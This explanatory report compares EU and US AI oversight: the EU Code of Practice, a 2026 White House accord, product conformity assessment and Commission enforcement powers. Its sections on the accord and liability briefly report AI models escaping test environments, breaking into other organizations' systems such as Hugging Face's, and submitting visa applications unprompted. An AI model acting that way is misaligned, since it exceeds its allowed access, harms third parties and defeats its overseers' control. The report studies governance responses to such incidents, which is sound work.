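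Signing the Code of Practice brings some practical benefits. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, which means less paperwork and fewer surprises for them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act also lets the Commission consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works.

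The main drawback of signing is that the Code is much more specific than the Act. For example, it sets deadlines in days for reporting serious incidents, while the Act has none. Officials therefore have a detailed list to check a signatory against. A company that does not sign has more freedom to choose its methods, but the Commission may reject them.

### Who has signed which document

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 on 1 August 2025. The big companies it named, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, are all still listed, so the decline seems to come from smaller firms. The large Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

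Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules in particular. It must therefore use what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means" to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

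Neither decision changes what the Act requires. If Meta places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it has the same duties as OpenAI and faces the same maximum fine.

| Company | Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Whole Code | Signed |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not listed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Whole Code | Not signed |

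Meta helped create the accord as well as signing it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarizes reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. He circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped win support for it. Meta therefore rejected a code tied to a law but helped write a pledge with no penalties. This is consistent with a preference for commitments that regulators can't enforce, although Meta said it objected to the Code's contents.

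Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the other executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House pledges, so they don't seem to oppose voluntary commitments in general. In November, Microsoft also joined OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral in signing President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which commits signatories to shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that this document also lacked effective enforcement (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

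### The four commitments in the accord

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain, "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI. The text fits on one page and asks each company for four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

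1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work as intended and that problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
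4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that problems get fixed.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The wording about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar cases.

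The accord's structure is close to the Code's on paper. The European Commission's October study of risk management under the Code lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. But the Code also requires developers to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The accord calls for companies to "empower" the internal team but lets each company decide what resources to provide.

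None of the four commitments requires a company to withhold a model that fails a test, let the government examine it or publish the results.

### The dates agreed in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the six companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

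| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and review compliance |

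The White House statement named SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The last item is the least firm. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January.

The audits themselves have no set date, so a company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and receive the first findings a year later. The companies have not committed to publishing those findings, and neither the accord nor the December statement sets auditing standards or qualifications for auditors.

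The auditor's job is unclear. In the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended. In the December statement, it monitors "model safety", a broader task. Suppose a company designs a filter to catch the most obvious requests for help with chemical weapons, and the filter does that. An auditor following the accord could report that the control works even if a slightly reworded request got through every time, while an auditor monitoring the model's safety would have to report the gap. Under the EU Code, external evaluators test the model itself.

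Financial audits have safeguards that the accord lacks. A company usually chooses and pays its own financial auditor too, but the auditor must be licensed and must check the accounts against detailed standards that the company didn't write. A listed company must also publish the auditor's opinion every year. The companies that signed the accord may eventually agree on comparable standards at their regular meetings. For now, the minimum standards due in January are "internal", and each company could presumably write its own.

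Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December dates do not resolve that objection. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, views the accord more favorably, as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, though with questions still unanswered. The dates support this view a little, because outsiders can at least ask on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor.

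### Pressure without penalties

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found that the White House had announced no way to enforce the accord. The companies may still have reasons to keep their commitments.

Reputation matters most to companies that sell to cautious customers. A bank choosing between two similar models might well prefer the one whose developer had passed an independent audit. But if the audits aren't published, the bank can't compare them, and a company that hired a strict auditor and fixed the problems would look the same to the bank as one whose lenient auditor found none.

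The federal government could use its purchasing contracts to make the promises enforceable. Agencies already have to request some documentation when they buy language models, and they could also make payment conditional on a safety audit. A company that knowingly lied about meeting that condition could be liable under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. The accord's four commitments do not mention contracts, so this remains theoretical.

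Officials also have less formal ways to apply pressure, as OpenAI and Anthropic learned in June when the government restricted their models. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first action was prompted by an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted by Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. This kind of pressure is probably the strongest at present, because the companies have seen the government act on short notice. It is also the least predictable, because it depends on the priorities of whoever is in office, and those officials could just as easily push a company to release a model faster.

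Investors have mixed interests. A serious accident could destroy much of a company's value, but so could falling behind its competitors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Anthropic still went public in November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would delay its offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

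The threat of legislation can make companies behave better to avoid stricter rules. The accord leaves open the possibility that Congress will one day turn its measures into law, and both Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start". However, Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, so companies that expected no law had little reason to behave better to prevent one.

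### Liability for false promises and for harm

A public promise can have legal consequences even when no law required the company to make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has often brought deception cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook, now Meta, of deceiving users about privacy, and Facebook settled by accepting a binding order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order.

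The accord would be harder to use in this way. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, and few people choose a chatbot based on whether its developer has a board committee. Vague wording also helps the companies. A company that says it "will aim" to hold a meeting can miss the date without having lied, unlike one that falsely says "We have hired an independent auditor." The FTC would also have to be willing to bring a case. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI, but not the FTC, as Duball pointed out.

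Investors can sue a listed company over materially false statements, including those about its safety controls. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act goes further by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer can therefore be fined for breaking a written promise, but only if the promise is in its framework.

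Lawsuits over harm don't depend on whether a company made a promise. OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The plaintiffs allege that the breach violated California's computer fraud law, and that OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that the models acted autonomously. If they win, the case could give developers a stronger reason to control their models than the accord does. But a court can only act after the damage has happened, and the case may take years.

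### Whether companies kept earlier promises

The best evidence on the 2023 White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen companies had signed by then, including the original seven. The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded each company on what it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent.

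The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average score of 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also get zero. A zero therefore means that the public had no way to tell whether the company had kept its promise, not necessarily that the company left its models unprotected.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific commitment, and four more joined later. They promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

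Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded them against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent. The criteria were stricter than anything the companies had agreed to in Seoul, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. But the frameworks generally lacked thresholds for pausing development, and without them, a company that intends to stop when a model becomes too dangerous will find it hard to do so.

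Two cases show how companies can stretch such commitments. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that applied only to future models and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the new version in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, described this first release as experimental, and took about three weeks to publish a model card. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

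Companies have been fairly good at producing documents, though they are sometimes late, but much less willing to provide evidence that would let others judge their conduct. If they treat the accord the same way, most will probably announce an auditor by the deadline, but the quality of the audits will remain hard to assess.

Even a good disclosure record gives limited information about a company's internal decisions. OpenAI scored highest on the 2023 commitments. But as Basu noted, on the day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organizations' systems.

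## When does an AI product need assessment before it can be sold?

In both the United States and the European Union, software that reads X-rays generally has to pass an outside review before a company can sell it, while software that ranks job applicants currently does not. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require a check of hiring software and other "high-risk" products, but in most cases the developer will do the check itself. For products, then, it is mostly inaccurate to describe the EU system as compulsory and the American one as voluntary.

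### Two routes to high-risk status

The AI Act classifies a product by its purpose, regardless of how much computing power its model needed. One category of high-risk AI system involves products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system falls into this category if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product.

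The other route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, justice and elections.

In July 2026 the European Union narrowed the meaning of "safety component" through the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act. A component now counts only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that stops lift doors from closing on someone would qualify, but software that sends the nearest lift to cut waiting times would not, unless a fault in it could hurt someone.

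A system with a listed use can be exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not, because the exception never applies to systems that profile people. A developer that relies on the exception must document its reasons before the sale and register the system in an EU database, although the Omnibus shortened the registration form.

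### What a high-risk system has to satisfy

The developer of a high-risk system must:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the product's life
- use relevant and representative data, and check it for bias
- write technical documentation and make the system keep automatic logs
- tell buyers how accurate the system is and where it tends to fail
- design the system so that a person can oversee it and override its output
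- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

Most of this is very general. The Act doesn't specify how accurate a hiring tool must be, or how far its scores for men and women may differ. The detail is supposed to come from "harmonised standards", which European standards organizations write at the Commission's request. If a developer follows these standards, the authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standards cover.

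### Who carries out the conformity assessment

A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets these requirements before it goes on the market. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who does the assessment. A "notified body" does any outside assessment. It is usually a private testing organization that a member state has approved.

| Type of system | Who checks it |
|---|---|
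| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and credit | The developer |
| Biometrics | The developer, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

DATUREX's *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces the procedure for developers that check their own products, under which no outsider has to read the documentation before the sale. The developer verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark that appears on many European products, and in most cases registers the product.

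Even some regulated products can avoid an outside check. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds high-risk AI, provided it also follows standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other listed uses without a new law. It first has to consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Capacity matters because companies could not sell their products if no notified body were available to perform a compulsory check.

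A developer must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the developer planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of the companies that make and use them:

| | Original date | New date |
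|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for machinery changed most in substance. An industrial robot with an AI safety system would have had to meet both the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation. The European Union has now moved machinery to the group of products, including cars and aircraft, that most of the AI Act does not directly cover. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers should therefore have one set of rules, with a similar level of protection if the Commission writes the requirements well.

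Medical devices remain subject to both the AI Act and device law, but the Omnibus is meant to reduce the overlap. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it will limit because a product law already gives people at least as much protection. Device law already requires manufacturers to manage risks, for example, so the Commission might decide that some of the AI Act's risk management requirements are redundant. Notified bodies that already assess devices can also check AI requirements under certain conditions, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

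Starting on 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans companies from placing any AI system on the EU market that is intended to create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The maker of an ordinary image generator would therefore be unwise to release it without testing its filters, even though no outside body has to approve the product.

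### Was the delay justified?

The EU said it delayed the requirements mainly because both the harmonised standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the system were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect.

The argument is strongest for biometrics. Without harmonised standards or a substitute from the Commission, every developer of a high-risk biometric system would need assessment by a notified body, and approval of those bodies was also running late. The argument is weaker for hiring software, because its developers can assess their own systems without standards, though with more uncertainty and expense.

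In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the delay and urged lawmakers to keep it as short as possible. For listed uses, people will wait another 16 months for the protections. The delay also rewards governments that failed to set up their authorities on time.

A less obvious drawback comes from the exemption for systems already on the market when the requirements take effect. A system keeps this exemption unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could keep selling it to private employers for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

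The postponement therefore gives developers more time and enlarges the group of products that may never have to comply. How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change, because few AI products stay the same for long.

### FDA review of AI medical devices

US federal law is stricter about medical devices than about AI models. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk and must authorize many of them before they can be sold. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the three main routes to authorization. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology.

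| Route | Type of device | What the manufacturer must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Usually moderate risk | It is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market | 1,553 |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no equivalent | It is safe and effective with suitable controls | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence that it is safe and effective | 21 |

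About 96 percent of the devices used the 510(k) route, which usually requires no new clinical trial. The manufacturer compares its device's purpose, technology and test performance with those of an older device. The route provides a real but limited outside check. The Radiological Society of North America notes that developers train most medical imaging models only on past patient data, and that trials that follow new patients are still relatively rare.

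AI software also changes more often than a scanner or a pacemaker. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a "predetermined change control plan" describing the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

The FDA can review only software that legally counts as a medical device. Congress has excluded programs for hospital administration and general wellness, as well as some that give doctors advice they can check independently. A general chatbot does not need FDA authorization merely because people ask it about their symptoms, since the requirement depends on the use the company intends. Mesko found no authorized device that used generative AI, the technology behind such chatbots. In a discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments by 19 October on how to evaluate such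 devices, including through benchmarks and clinical confirmation.

The FDA also has a pilot program, TEMPO, that lets manufacturers of certain digital devices for chronic disease ask the agency not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorization while they collect data from real use.

### A test of whether experienced developers need review

The company Harrison.ai supported a petition to exempt several types of radiology AI from the FDA's 510(k) review if the manufacturer already had clearance for a similar product. Under the exemption, the manufacturer would have judged the risks and decided how to monitor the device after sale. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026.

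The agency looked at every device it had cleared over several years in one category of diagnostic software. It had put all the applications for these devices on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers had obtained clearance for such software before.

The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would easily notice errors. If software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, a doctor often can't tell without a biopsy whether the warning is correct.

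This is some of the best available evidence against relying on developers to check themselves, as the EU will do for most listed uses. The evidence is limited because the FDA was defending its own role and chose the category. A hold usually means officials want more information, and does not show that the product would have harmed anyone. Still, if experienced medical companies regularly submit inadequate tests to a regulator they know will read them, makers of hiring software are unlikely to do better when no outsider has to review their tests.

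### Vehicles: American manufacturers certify themselves

Carmakers selling in the US certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve a new model or its driving software before sale. It can test vehicles afterward, investigate defects and order recalls. In the EU, a national authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it.

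The American system for cars therefore resembles the EU's future system for hiring software, because in both the manufacturer declares that its product complies and officials can check later. But many vehicle standards set a measurable test. One requires a car braking from 100 kilometers per hour to stop within 70 meters, which anyone with a track can check. Neither system has an equally simple test for how well a car drives itself or how fairly hiring software ranks people.

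### Example: software that reads X-rays

Suppose a company develops software that marks possible lung tumors on chest X-rays.

In the US, the company would probably use the 510(k) route. It would find a similar device on the market, test its own software on X-rays with known diagnoses and send the results to the FDA. It could not sell the software until the agency agreed that it was substantially equivalent to the existing device.

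If the company expected to retrain the software for a new brand of scanner, it could include a change plan in its FDA submission. The plan might require the new version to find at least 92 of 100 known tumors without raising more false alarms than before. A version that passed could go to hospitals without another FDA review. Detecting broken ribs would be a new use and would probably need a new submission.

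Under EU medical device law, diagnostic software like this generally already needs a certificate from a notified body, regardless of the AI Act. From 2 August 2028, the same assessment will also cover the Act's requirements, so the notified body might ask whether the training images represented older patients or those with other lung diseases. If the company puts the product on the market before that date, the Act's requirements will apply only if the design later changes significantly.

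The biggest difference is that a federal agency authorizes the device in the US, while a notified body makes the decision in the EU. The company chooses and pays the notified body, and public authorities supervise it.

### Example: software that ranks job applicants

A second company sells software that reads CVs and scores each applicant. The EU's AI Act classifies this use as high-risk, but a product launched today needs no conformity assessment under the Act.

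For a version launched after 2 December 2027, the company itself would have to check for bias. Suppose its tests show that the tool shortlists 30 percent of men and 20 percent of equally qualified women. The Act requires the company to address bias that is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but sets no maximum gap between groups. The company would have to investigate the cause, decide what to change and record its reasoning. To test for ethnic bias, the company may use sensitive personal data if other data would not work and it follows strict safeguards.

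If the company built its hiring tool by adapting someone else's general chatbot, it would be responsible for the high-risk product. The European Union requires the chatbot's developer to supply documentation, disclose known weaknesses and provide access for testing, unless the developer clearly ruled out such uses in advance. In that case, the company would still have to meet the requirements, perhaps with much less information about the model.

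In the US, no federal law requires anyone to assess the tool before it is sold. Discrimination law applies once employers use the tool, and covers some practices that disadvantage a group unintentionally. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits. The next month, a federal judge in California allowed applicants over 40 to pursue an age discrimination claim together against Workday, whose software helps employers screen candidates. But a rejected applicant usually sees neither the score nor how the tool treated other people, so many would have no reason to suspect that they had a case.

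## Who can inspect a model, and what can they order?

In the European Union, the Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose AI model, test it, require safeguards and have it taken off the market. It can fine a developer that refuses to cooperate. No US federal agency has a comparable set of powers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, cannot stop a release or compel a developer to provide access. Other agencies can force companies to hand over records or limit who receives a model, but only under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

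| Body | Source of its authority | Can it demand information or access? | Can it restrict a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | AI Act | Yes | Yes |
| Scientific Panel (EU) | AI Act | Only through the AI Office | No |
| National authorities (EU) | AI Act | For models, only through the AI Office | Not models, but many finished AI systems |
| CAISI | Commerce Department and agreements with developers | No | No |
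| NSA, CISA and Treasury | Executive Order 14409, for their roles in model testing | No | No |
| Task force under the Director of National Intelligence | The president | No | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | FTC Act | Yes, in investigations and studies | Only through a settlement or legal proceedings |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Export control law | Some records | It can restrict exports and foreign nationals' access |

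### The AI Office and national authorities

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. The office's decisions are legally the Commission's. A French authority that objected to OpenAI's training data summary could not fine the company under these rules, but it could ask the Commission to act.

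National authorities mainly supervise finished AI systems. Suppose a German company sells hiring software built on another developer's model. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a German authority would check the software. If the authority needed information about the model to finish its investigation, it could ask the AI Office, which would have 30 days to supply whatever the Office considered relevant.

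The Digital Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of some finished systems. The office is solely responsible for a system when the same company or group develops both it and the underlying model, according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 75*. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) mentions that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, so ChatGPT qualifies on the second ground as well as the first. Exceptions include medical devices and other regulated products, critical infrastructure, and certain systems provided by banks or police.

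If a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to investigate. The office has up to four months to reply that it will act or explain why it won't. This means the 27 member states don't each have to hire specialists in systems such as ChatGPT, but the AI Office has more work to do.

### The Scientific Panel

The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms. Most work in universities, and their fields include model testing, cyberattacks and measuring the computing used in training. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair. The panel also includes the Canadian deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

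The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90* allows this when the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires an alert to have the support of a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members. Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It can close the alert without acting.

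The panel can't demand documents from a developer. An expert who needs them must first win the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the expert leading the task and two colleagues may see them.

The panel might therefore have to write an alert mostly from public information, while the best evidence is in a Model Report that most of its members can't read. The regulation provides for pay only when the AI Office requests the work, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid. These rules are better suited to a panel that advises the office than to one that is supposed to notice what the office has missed.

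### Requests for information

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must set a deadline.

The AI Office titled its first requests, sent in August, "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considered misleading. Developers must answer these requests. A developer that ignores one, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined even if its model meets every other requirement.

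### Evaluating a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model, but it must first consult the AI Board. The Office may do this to check compliance when the documents it has obtained are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel.

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August. The Commission must specify what access it wants, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can ask for:

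- use of the model through an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests
- the source code and the model's weights
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs
- any access that the developer gives its own employees

The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed. Without one, a developer could technically comply by providing a connection too slow to finish tests in which a model works through thousands of steps.

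Where necessary, the Commission can make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so that the developer can't learn the test questions.

These powers go well beyond the access developers give most external evaluators. An evaluator with the weights could, for example, train a copy of the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and then measure what the copy can do.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, either through an open call or directly from the Scientific Panel. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with developers in at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify them. A strict ban might exclude many of the people who know how to do this work, though it would be simpler. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection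 is justified.

### Requiring changes or withdrawing a model

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to comply with its documentation and copyright duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. These are "requests" under the Act, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one.

The Commission can require measures to reduce a risk only if it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Before requiring them, it may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter.

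The article lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and EU representatives, but oddly omits the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission could still fine a developer for skipping its safety tests, but it would apparently have to evaluate the model before making the developer add safeguards.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests a breach, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. A developer might challenge this power in court, because neither Article 93 nor the article on fines mentions interim measures, and an implementing regulation can't add new powers to the Act.

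### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the calculation is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

Using the previous year's turnover favors companies that are growing quickly. If this company's turnover rose to €50 billion this year, the maximum would still be €600 million, or 1.2 percent of its current turnover.

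The Commission can fine a developer only for intentional or negligent conduct, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It first sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's full file, while the developer's own staff see a version without other companies' secrets.

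The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

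### Can the Commission test a model before its release?

The AI Act does not clearly allow the Commission to evaluate models before release, although Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can. The better reading is that the Commission cannot force a developer to hand over a model that has never been on the EU market.

Article 92 doesn't mention timing. However, Article 2(8), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" involving a model before it goes on the market. The Act also defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and a company with an unreleased model has not yet placed it on the market.

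Article 75 supports this reading. It explicitly makes the AI Office responsible for testing certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale, normally through notified bodies. The lawmakers wrote no such rule for general-purpose models, which suggests that they left it out deliberately.

There are two reasonable arguments that the Commission can act before a model's release. Developers have some duties before release, such as notifying the Commission when training will exceed 10^25 operations, and the Commission could argue that it needs to investigate breaches of them. It could also point to its power to order interim measures that prevent a model from "being made available on the market". But the Act uses "making available" for any supply of a model, including one already on sale, so the phrase doesn't settle whether the Commission can act before release, and only the Court of Justice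 can decide that.

The Commission can ask for early access to a model during technical discussions with its developer, but the developer does not have to agree. Once the model is on the EU market, the Commission can demand access.

### US agencies that depend on cooperation

The Commerce Department created CAISI without a specific statute and placed it inside NIST, which does not regulate AI developers. CAISI can't subpoena a company or order it to fix a problem. If a developer ended its agreement, CAISI would have to wait for the model's release and test whatever version was available.

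Executive Order 14409 made the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly responsible for the voluntary process for models that are good at hacking (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Lawyers disagree about who leads it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the Treasury as working with the other two agencies, while Ropes & Gray (2026) describes a group led by the NSA. The NSA's director clearly makes the most important decision, which is which models the process covers. Ropes & Gray points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

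The three agencies contribute different things:

- **The NSA** has experts in hacking and codebreaking, and can work with secret information about attacks.
- **CISA**, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. It can order civilian federal agencies to remove risky software from their networks, and might be able to do this with an AI model. It can't order the developer to withdraw the model from other customers.
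- **The Treasury** has close contacts with banks. It also has a leading role in the clearinghouse for software flaws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

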